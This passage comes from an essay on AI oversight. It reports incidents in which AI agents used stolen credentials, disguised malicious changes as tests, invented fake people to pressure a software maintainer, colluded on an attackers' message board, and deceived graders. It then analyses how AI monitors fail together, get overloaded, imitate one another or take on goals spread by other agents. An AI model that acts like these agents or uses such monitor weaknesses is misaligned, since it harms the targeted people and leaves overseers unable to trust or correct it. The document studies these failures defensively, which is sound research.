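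The analysts' tendency to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading is more worrying, because it biases the findings in one direction. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private programs, labelled to look like a routine test. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first had been too harsh, because the agent had obtained approval from the attackers' message board, even though the board had no right to approve anything.

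The second monitor behaved as a redirected monitor does, and it made the judgement more lenient. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either analyst was lying. But they could not rule out deception elsewhere, because the same model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was forbidden, and reading about such cooperation might have encouraged more of it. Cotra told Axios that the researchers do not believe the model deceived them, but cannot confirm this (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

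The AI analysts reported that agents very rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. This finding calls for caution, because an analyst that sympathised with the agents would tend to miss that kind of behaviour. The finding that almost no agent considered alerting people is probably more reliable, because a sympathetic analyst would have little reason to overlook an attempt to do the right thing.

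The human investigators also had something to lose. OpenAI invited them, agreed the questions with them and could remove any non-public information from their report, so their position partly resembled that of the auditors in Gujarat whom the factories hired. The investigators took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues say they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. This affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

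### Mythos 5 and the 2025 espionage campaign

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access allowed and the developers' hacking filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

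In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas. The agent used another false account to try to discredit Demir, but the maintainer refused the code. Demir, whom nobody had assigned to monitor anything, acted much like one of Hurwicz's intervenors. The institute acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

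AISI, too, had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. The activity went on for about three days before a general security alert flagged data leaving one of its systems. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

These agents also cooperated without permission. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. So unapproved cooperation is not limited to OpenAI's models. Errors in the instructions led some agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed to complete the exercise properly, so misbehavior may not require an impossible task. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

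The third incident is older than the other two, and here people directed the attack. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for a cyber espionage campaign. According to Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the group divided the work among several agents so that each part looked harmless. The monitoring was running but did not recognise the parts as one operation. This is the only one of the three incidents in which the evidence points to a failure of working AI monitors, and nothing suggests that those monitors had goals of their own.

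### The Cooperative AI Foundation's lessons

Anderson draws four lessons from the incidents. The review relied on earlier disclosures and appeared on the same day as the two reports on Hugging Face, so readers can check its claims against fuller evidence.

A group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe on its own. In the espionage campaign, for example, no single agent's work gave the operation away. The Hugging Face attack supports a weaker claim. The agents achieved things together that they probably could not have done alone, but most seem to have been looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. Anderson also makes this point, and suggests that agents already looking for ways to cheat may have been easier to influence because the group's behaviour justified their own.

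The second is that agents may go wrong together, so a monitor should run on a different model from the worker, ideally one from a different model family. The jump from 20% to over 90% is striking evidence that agents can change course together. But nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, facing similar tasks and reading the same board, so we cannot tell from this incident how much of the change came from their shared design and how much from their messages.

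The third lesson, that groups of rogue agents will tend towards more ambitious goals, has less support, and Anderson calls the evidence on it mixed. The agents did start to collect access and tools that might be useful in general. But even the attack on Hugging Face mostly served the modest aim of passing a test, and the agent that had organised much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest when the attack turned up nothing that would help with the test.

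All of these lessons rest on a few unusual cases. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an unreleased prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and then gave impossible tasks with its safeguards off. The fuller set of transcripts covers over 90% of the activity on the board, but OpenAI selected it by searching for agents that had used the board, so it provides little evidence about the tens of thousands of other agents, most of which never joined. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% used the board, and those were probably unrepresentative. OpenAI also limited the researchers to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and had them paraphrase the rest. The researchers say they noted any other removals that were important to their conclusions.

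Anderson's fourth lesson is that training agents to have one desirable trait may undermine another. Developers want agents that cooperate on legitimate work without colluding, and that resist manipulation without fighting one another. Anderson adds that adding another AI grader will not solve the problem while bad behaviour still earns high rewards, because models will be under pressure to hide it better. The OpenAI agents partly fit this prediction. They put a great deal of work into deceiving a grader they had only read about, but made little effort to hide their reasoning, where a monitor would have found the whole plan.

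## Whether adding more monitors makes oversight safer

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of violations, and the principal adds two more that are just as good. Any one of them can raise the alarm, so a violation gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens to one violation in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). This is the argument for redundancy, or having spare safeguards in case one fails.

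Now suppose that a fifth of each monitor's misses have a cause that all the monitors share, such as a kind of violation that none of them recognises. These shared misses make up 2% of all violations, and adding more monitors like these doesn't catch them. The remaining misses, 8% of all violations for each monitor, are still independent, so three monitors together miss 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05%, which is about twenty times the 0.1% they would miss if all their misses were independent.

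| Monitors | Violations missed if all misses are independent | Violations missed if a fifth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0003% |

The second monitor is still well worth having because it removes almost three quarters of the misses. The third removes far fewer, and the fourth and fifth remove almost none. To get the miss rate below 2%, the principal has to address the shared cause.

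Adding monitors also adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of clean logs, three that err independently will together flag about 14%. If the principal acts only when at least two of the three flag a log, false alarms fall to 0.7%, but the monitors then miss 2.8% of violations even if their errors are fully independent.

### Separate programs that failed together

Engineers have long hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. The best-known test of whether such versions fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification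 and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Knight and Leveson's statistics imply that this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

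The students had not copied these mistakes, since versions from both universities failed on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. The difficulty of a task can therefore cause shared failures even among people who have never met.

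The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, although one of the most experienced also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than they would if their failures were independent, not that they are useless. Interest in the method has revived because language models make extra versions easy to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes.

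### Errors that language models share

Language models learn from much of the same text, so we can expect them to share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from the same company agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

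Kim and colleagues measured whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A monitor that can only pass or flag a log has one way to miss a violation, so it matters more whether two monitors miss the same logs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure closer to this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It is zero when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it rises as their mistakes overlap more. Across 130 models, the overlap grew with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

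Goel and colleagues also found that nine AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. A company that chooses a different model as its monitor to avoid self-preference may therefore still get some favouritism.

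Newer models show the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), every model was wrong. A standard statistical model based on how strongly the errors of pairs of models correlate predicted 2.1%. Checking monitors two at a time can thus make a large panel look safer than it is. With only 17 such problems, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the true rate is probably 1.7 to 3.4 times the predicted rate.

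Another way to describe shared errors is by how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6.

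All nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. "Wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions that divided people, so some of these errors are debatable. But on a different kind of task, the panel was also worth only 2.0 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and only 2.9 on a dataset about safety.

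A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models making the same mistake often outnumbered the correct ones. This is a reason to investigate an alarm from any one monitor instead of waiting for a majority, if the principal can handle the false alarms.

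These studies used exam questions and short judgements, so their figures can't be applied directly to monitors reading long logs. The results still make it hard to defend a safety claim based on multiplying the monitors' miss rates together.

### Why more guards may mean less security

Human guards share blind spots too, and adding more of them can change how everybody behaves. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan responded in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security.

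Sagan argues in part that guards can fail together, as in the arithmetic above. A new guard is also a new insider, with access that an outside attacker lacks. If each guard has a 1% chance of helping a thief, and one helper is enough, a site with ten guards has nearly a 10% chance of employing at least one who would help. Guards may also shirk because they expect colleagues to deal with any trouble, and managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

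The danger from a monitor that defects depends on what it can do alone. If it can only raise an alarm, it cannot silence the other monitors. But if any one monitor's approval is enough to let an action through, each new monitor gives the AI worker another chance to find a lenient one. Adding monitors can also make a company overconfident, whatever each monitor is able to do. A company with three monitors might give its AI workers access to systems that it would have withheld if it had only one.

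Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*. Bunn suggested other ways extra security could backfire, such as by making guards feel less like valued members of a team, and cited interviews indicating that this was happening at some American plants. But Bunn pointed out, as Sagan had acknowledged, that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

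In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a generic security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared failures. A simulation can show that these effects could outweigh the benefit of another guard, but not whether they do at a particular site.

### Bystanders, and agents that leave it to others

The classic evidence on shirking is an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom until one of the voices, a recording, seemed to be having a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who believed four others were.

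The victim needs only one listener to go for help. If listeners decided independently, the chance that at least one would go is 84% with five listeners at 31% each, and 86% with two at 62% each. Shirking would therefore have cancelled out almost all the benefit of having more listeners, leaving the victim about as likely to get help.

Later research suggests that the bystander effect is weaker in serious situations. Fischer and colleagues reviewed decades of experiments in *The Bystander-Effect* (2011) and found that other people's presence discouraged helping less in dangerous emergencies. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

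Language models' training data includes descriptions of these experiments, so the results of repeating them on models are hard to interpret. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) reproduced Darley and Latané's result with simulated agents. But *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that models show some classic psychological effects only when the prompt names the experiment. A better test is to give a group of agents ordinary work and see whether they neglect something that a lone agent would have dealt with.

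*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models, both alone and in teams. In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine copies wrote a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

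The teams tended to favor saving money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable its model is or how the model behaves alone.

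Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not reliably help. They tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also tried all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The best results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements. Averaged over the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The safety lead alone raised it by 26 points.

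The teams seem to have done worse because responsibility was spread out. They were less likely than a lone agent to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it was missing patients. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these differences accounted for 84% of the lone agent's advantage, though the link was weaker for the recommender.

The scoring rewards caution more than good judgement, since a program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score. Also, most of the agents were coders with their own subtasks, and a monitor whose only job is to find violations may be less likely to leave them to others. Still, the failure of added review is a direct warning to companies that want to make a team safer by having its members check one another.

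Peers can also weaken an agent's judgement without making it shirk. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that other AI models had endorsed a wrong answer. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not give way on any of the three benchmarks. Peers from the model's own family had more influence than a mixed group. Despite the paper's title, these results are mainly evidence of conformity rather than a bystander effect. In one condition, the reasoning was right in 68% of cases but the final answer in only 23%, so the model had often reasoned correctly and then deferred to its peers. A second monitor should therefore reach its verdict before it sees the first one's.

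### When a second monitor helps

People often suggest choosing the second monitor from a different model family, as Anderson recommended after the Hugging Face attack. This seems to help only modestly with honest mistakes. In a pool of 15 models, Chen found that errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on an easier mix of questions, and at 0.40 and 0.38 on harder questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between related and unrelated models. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026), which studied panels of monitors, found that a panel's gain depends on its members' skill and not measurably on their family.

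The choice of model family may matter more when a monitor defects. In Lynch and colleagues' test, which used cases likely to tempt Claude models, a second monitor from another company would have exposed most of the false labels. But a company that uses an outside monitor has to let it read internal logs, and that monitor may be less skilled than the company's own model.

Monitors can also differ in what they see. Published designs usually show every monitor the same information, according to *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), and monitors that see the same information can fail together. In the billing example, one monitor could read the whole log while another saw only the commands and their results. The second would not read the worker's excuse that the public site was the usual fallback, but it would also lack the context to recognise a legitimate exception, so it would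 probably raise more false alarms. Anthropic's automated check improved when it received more information about its surroundings. Designers should therefore replace the worker's account with independent facts, such as a record of who can open a site, rather than just show the monitor less.

A different incentive helped in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, where the safety lead was responsible for the result that the other coders neglected. Because treating a patient cost $3,500 more than discharging one, a program that caught more sepsis cases also spent more, on top of the cost of running the agent. A principal that appoints such a monitor must accept that it will sometimes slow the work or make it more expensive.

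People's errors seem to be more independent than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three companies' models correlated at 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. On Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, while the AI panel never exceeded 2.5. But independent reviewers are little use if they aren't paying attention, and Anthropic's human testers often seem not to have been.

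A person also needs the authority to stop the work and enough understanding to use that authority. OpenAI's staff may have lacked that understanding when they let the test continue in June. The main drawback of human review is the time it takes to read the logs, so people normally read only what AI monitors have flagged. They can see violations that all the monitors missed only if they also read a sample of the unflagged logs.

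### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Some extra monitors can also act on what they find, for example by cutting off a worker's access. The principal will then want them to be *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct them or shut them down. Theorists study this with the off-switch game, in which an agent is unsure whether an action would do good or harm. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either approve the action or switch the agent off. If the agent believes the person always chooses correctly, acting at once never serves it better than waiting, because waiting lets it use what the person knows.

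If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the agent waits only when it is uncertain enough about the action's value. Suppose its beliefs about that value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratically the person chooses. The agent then waits if μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ = 2 and β = 1, it acts without asking if it expects the action to be worth more than 2.

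*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are corrigible alone can be incorrigible as a group. In its example, two countries' AI systems detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each can respond at once, wait for its government's approval, or switch off. The table gives one system's payoffs, from an earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues.

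| | Other system acts | Other system waits | Other system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the other system is off, waiting earns 5 and acting earns 4, so each system is corrigible on its own. If both wait, each earns 6 and neither has a reason to change. But if one acts, the other earns 3 by acting and 2 by waiting, so both acting without approval is also a Nash equilibrium, although it leaves both worse off than if they had waited. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if, in every equilibrium, no agent would rather act or switch off than wait, so this group is not corrigible.

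With these payoffs, a system does better by acting only if it thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to act, so mild suspicion would not be enough to cause trouble. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that two individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group when the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. They call this result "knife-edge" because incorrigible groups appear in several cases where the values do not add up this way.

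The proofs concern agents that calculate their best response, so they don't establish how often groups of language models would behave this way. But they give principals a reason to test monitors together before letting them act. Two monitors that each wait for staff when tested alone might both cut off a worker's access early if each expects the other to act first. Monitoring agents one at a time has a similar weakness, because it can miss wrongdoing that many agents have divided among themselves.

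## How one monitor's failure spreads to others

One monitor's failure can start a cascade when the remaining monitors become overloaded, copy the one that failed, or pick up a goal from other agents. Most of what is known about overload and imitation comes from mathematical models that predate today's AI agents, but researchers have tested the spread of goals directly on language models.

### Overload

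Suppose ten monitors share 900 logs a day and each can read 100. If one stops working, the other nine have exactly 100 each and still read everything. If two stop, the remaining eight have 112.5 each. If too much work makes a monitor fail, all eight then fail too and no logs are read. The table compares this group with one in which each monitor can read 130 logs.

| Monitors lost | Logs for each remaining monitor | Capacity of 100 | Capacity of 130 |
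|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | group survives | group survives |
| 2 | 112.5 | all fail | group survives |
| 3 | 128.6 | all fail | group survives |
| 4 | 150 | all fail | all fail |

With the larger capacity, the group can lose three monitors instead of one, and the remaining seven will still read every log. But a company that tracks only the number of unread logs would see no sign of danger until the fourth loss.

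Whether the failure spreads depends on what an overloaded monitor does with the extra logs. If the eight monitors with a capacity of 100 left them unread, they would still read 800 of the 900 logs without a cascade. An AI monitor might do worse if it spread a fixed amount of computing over all its logs. In Lynch and colleagues' first tests, Claude Opus 4.8 often used up its token limit without reaching a verdict, and a monitor with slightly too little computing for each log might also fail to reach one on most of its logs. To avoid this, a company can have each monitor finish one log before starting the next and record which logs it skipped.

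*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) studies overload in networks such as power grids and the internet. In the model, traffic between any two nodes takes the shortest path, and a node's load is the number of such paths that pass through it. Each node can carry (1 + α) times its normal load, so α is its spare capacity as a fraction of its normal load. For the ten monitors, α is 11% when each can read 100 logs and 44% when each can read 130. When a node fails, traffic takes other routes and may overload the nodes along them.

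The damage depended on how evenly the network spread its load. In a network of 5,000 nodes with three links each, removing the busiest node caused no cascade, even with α at 5%. In another network of about the same size, where a few nodes had far more links than the rest, removing one of the busiest nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others, even with α at 20%. Removing a node at random usually did little harm, because most nodes carried little traffic.

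If a company sends every log through one initial filter, or every alert through one coordinating agent, its network of monitors becomes uneven. It would then need to protect that filter or coordinator first, because spare capacity elsewhere may not make up for losing it. In the uneven network, losing one of the busiest nodes shrank the connected part by more than 20%, even when every node could carry twice its normal load.

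Overload cascades happen in power grids. Physics Today's *Removing nodes in a network can protect against cascading failures* recounts how a generator failure in Ohio in August 2003 led to a blackout that affected 50 million people. None of the three AI incidents described earlier was an overload cascade, and two of them had no AI monitor to overload. Unlike power stations, monitors watch workers that may break more rules when they notice a lapse, so enforcement swamping can add to the load on the remaining monitors.

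### Imitation

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how much a crowd's behaviour can depend on one person. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts to riot. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

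If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still riots, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody follows. The number of rioters falls from a hundred to one, even though the crowd is almost identical.

The same could happen with 100 monitors, each of which stops reporting once a certain number of others (its threshold) are silent. A monitor might behave this way if it took the others' silence as a sign that the conduct was allowed. If the thresholds ran from 0 to 99, the monitor with threshold 0 would never report, and its silence would eventually lead all the others to stop. If the monitor with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2, only the monitor with threshold 0 would be silent. A company that tested its monitors one at a time could not tell these two groups apart, because 99 monitors in each group report when alone.

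Copies of one model probably have similar thresholds. If every monitor's threshold is five, the others keep reporting until five have stopped for some other reason, and then they all stop at once. The sudden rise in participation in the Hugging Face attack may have happened this way, and the Argentine police revolts may also have spread by imitation, though both have other possible explanations.

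There is some evidence that language models have different thresholds for following their peers. In Shehata and Li's experiment, GPT-5.4 often deferred to mistaken peers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. The experiment used benchmark questions, so it did not measure how many silent peers it would take to stop a monitor from reporting a violation.

In Granovetter's crowd, everyone can see everyone else. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, let each member see only its neighbours in a network, and made the threshold a share of those neighbours. A monitor with *k* neighbours is "vulnerable" if one silent neighbour is enough to silence it, which means that its threshold is at most 1/*k*. One failure can spread through a large random network only if enough vulnerable monitors are linked to one another. Watts's condition is

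Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *ρₖ* *pₖ* > *z*

where *pₖ* is the share of monitors with *k* neighbours, *ρₖ* is the share of those that are vulnerable, and *z* is the average number of neighbours.

If every monitor has four neighbours, the condition becomes 12*ρ* > 4, so more than a third of the monitors must be vulnerable. A monitor silenced by one neighbour has three others, and the chain keeps growing only if, on average, more than one of those three is vulnerable.

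Suppose every monitor in this network has a threshold of 30%. One silent neighbour out of four is 25%, so a single failure does not spread. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 50%, the average is still 30%, but 37.5% of the monitors have a threshold of 25% or less, and a cascade becomes possible. Watts found more generally that varied thresholds make a network more prone to cascades. This complicates the advice to use monitors from different model families. A mixed group may share fewer errors, but it is also more likely to include monitors that are easy to silence. This drawback disappears if the monitors cannot see one another's verdicts.

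Large cascades occur only between a lower and an upper level of connectivity, as *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* explains. A failure cannot travel far when monitors have very few neighbours, but a monitor with very many is little affected by one falling silent. Watts found that cascades near the upper level are rare but enormous. A network near that level may survive many small failures and then collapse after a failure that looks just like them.

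Watts's condition applies only when the cascade starts from very few failures. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that with enough initial failures, a large cascade happens whatever the thresholds are. A single shared fault can cause that many failures. If a faulty update silenced a third of the monitors at once, even remaining monitors with a threshold of 30% might fail too.

### Goals that pass from agent to agent

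What a monitor reads can also change its purpose. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how far an idea can spread among agents when part of the idea is to pass it on. They had another language model rewrite the messages carrying the idea over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best.

In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project. One of them had instructions to spread an idea and could only send messages. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the belief that AI should rule over people. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if, at the end, its own memory file clearly advocated the idea.

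Harmless ideas spread on nearly every model tested. The belief in AI rule spread on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini agents that adopted this belief rarely did anything seriously harmful, but they often discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not adopted it. Sometimes the agents doing so had started out without the belief. Such a group might target a monitor that kept objecting.

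In the other experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards, so an idea could survive only in their files. Some messages lasted ten meetings in a row, though the idea often changed. One message about American dominance turned into a remark about the agents' dependence on a particular kind of computer.

An agent that had copied the message into its standing instructions passed it on 55% of the time, compared with 17% for an agent that had stored it in an ordinary file. The number of carriers tends to grow when each one passes the message to more than one new agent on average, which takes two meetings with new agents at the 55% rate and six at the 17% rate. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions should therefore slow the spread considerably.

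GPT-5.4 had rejected the belief in AI rule, but it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages that asked agents to do something, such as create an advertisement or delete files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread these messages even when they were in its own instructions, and warned the other agent instead.

The simplest defence, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions, was also the most effective. It stopped nearly all transmission, even after the researchers tried to develop messages that could overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to remove the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the present risk is real but limited. They also found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, although some people or agents had tried. Anderson agrees that the risk is currently easy to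 mitigate, but suggests that the ideas likely to arise and spread in real groups of agents may be hard to simulate.

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied a bias that a reader of the messages would not notice. They told one agent to favour a number that also made the model more likely to favour a certain animal, for reasons nobody fully understands. The agent then talked about the number with a second agent, which talked with a third, and so on down a chain of six. They excluded conversations that mentioned the animal.

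The bias weakened at each step. When the animal was a lion, the first agent named it about 20 times as often as it did after a conversation about a random number. The sixth agent named it about twice as often. Only three of the ten animals tested still showed a clear effect at the sixth agent. A similar test on truthfulness used a chain of three agents. The gap in accuracy between the numbers with the best and worst effects was 1.8 percentage points for the first agent and 1.3 for the third. Talking about any of these numbers lowered accuracy by more than either gap, so the hidden bias caused only a small part of the loss. The main model was a small one from 2024.

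Because the messages look innocent, a filter for harmful content would not catch this bias. But the link between a number and an animal differs from model to model, so a monitor built on a different model should be much less susceptible to the bias. Weckbecker and colleagues did not test this. If it is right, it is a better reason to choose a different model than the small reduction in shared errors.

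Neither study included a monitor, and Anderson says it is still unclear whether this kind of spread can reach monitors. A monitor reads far more of the workers' writing than most agents do, which increases its exposure. But it also has a specific task, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with tasks spread ideas less, mainly because the work distracted them from passing the message on. A monitor could pass an idea on if other monitors read its reports, but not if it sends its verdicts only to a person. The closest real case is the AI analyst that adopted the attackers' viewpoint during the Hugging Face investigation.

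### The person at the end of the chain

The last monitor is usually a person who reads what the AI monitors flag. Suppose the ten monitors wrongly flag 5% of the 900 logs they check each day. The reviewer then gets 45 false alarms a day, which take seven and a half hours at ten minutes each. If overloaded monitors become less accurate and wrongly flag 10%, the reviewer has about five minutes for each alert in the same working time, including any that are real.

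Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents also makes people worse at oversight over time. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to step in when the machine cannot handle a problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

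Weak review can then affect the agents' training. Suppose a worker fails and can either report the failure or write a confident summary that hides it. Reviewers approve the honest report 50% of the time. Alert reviewers approve the misleading summary 10% of the time, but tired ones approve it 70% of the time. If the developer trains the model on these approvals, it becomes more honest when the reviewers were alert and more misleading when they were tired. Misleading summaries are harder to review, so the next round of approvals may be even worse.

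Monitors could fail in the same way if a developer trained them on which alerts the reviewers upheld. A reviewer who dismissed real violations would train the monitor not to flag them, and this would also change every other monitor built on that model. One tired reviewer could weaken many monitors, including some whose alerts that reviewer had never read.

Mitchell and colleagues offer the loop as a possibility but do not measure it. There is fairly good evidence that people tire within a session, as Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after fifty or more requests. It is less certain that people lose skill over months of overseeing agents. To the possible objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while its plan is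 still unfolding.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to keep human review working. An organisation could plant known errors in the agents' work and give reviewers a break or a different task when they miss one. It could also have reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit from approving the work. Breaks and rotation require more staff, and planted errors take up reviewing time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risk of workplace surveillance, since managers could misuse the results of these checks to rate employees. They do not test any of the measures on people who oversee AI agents.

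### What stops a cascade

*Spare capacity* protects against overload. If the price of monitoring is proportional to capacity, raising each monitor's limit from 100 logs to 130 costs 30% more, and on a normal day the group would use only 69% of the capacity it paid for. Spare capacity doesn't protect against imitation or the spread of goals, since a monitor with time to spare can still copy its neighbours. Motter and Lai tested spare capacity only in simulated networks. A company could test it on its own AI monitors by switching some of them off during a trial with planted violations.

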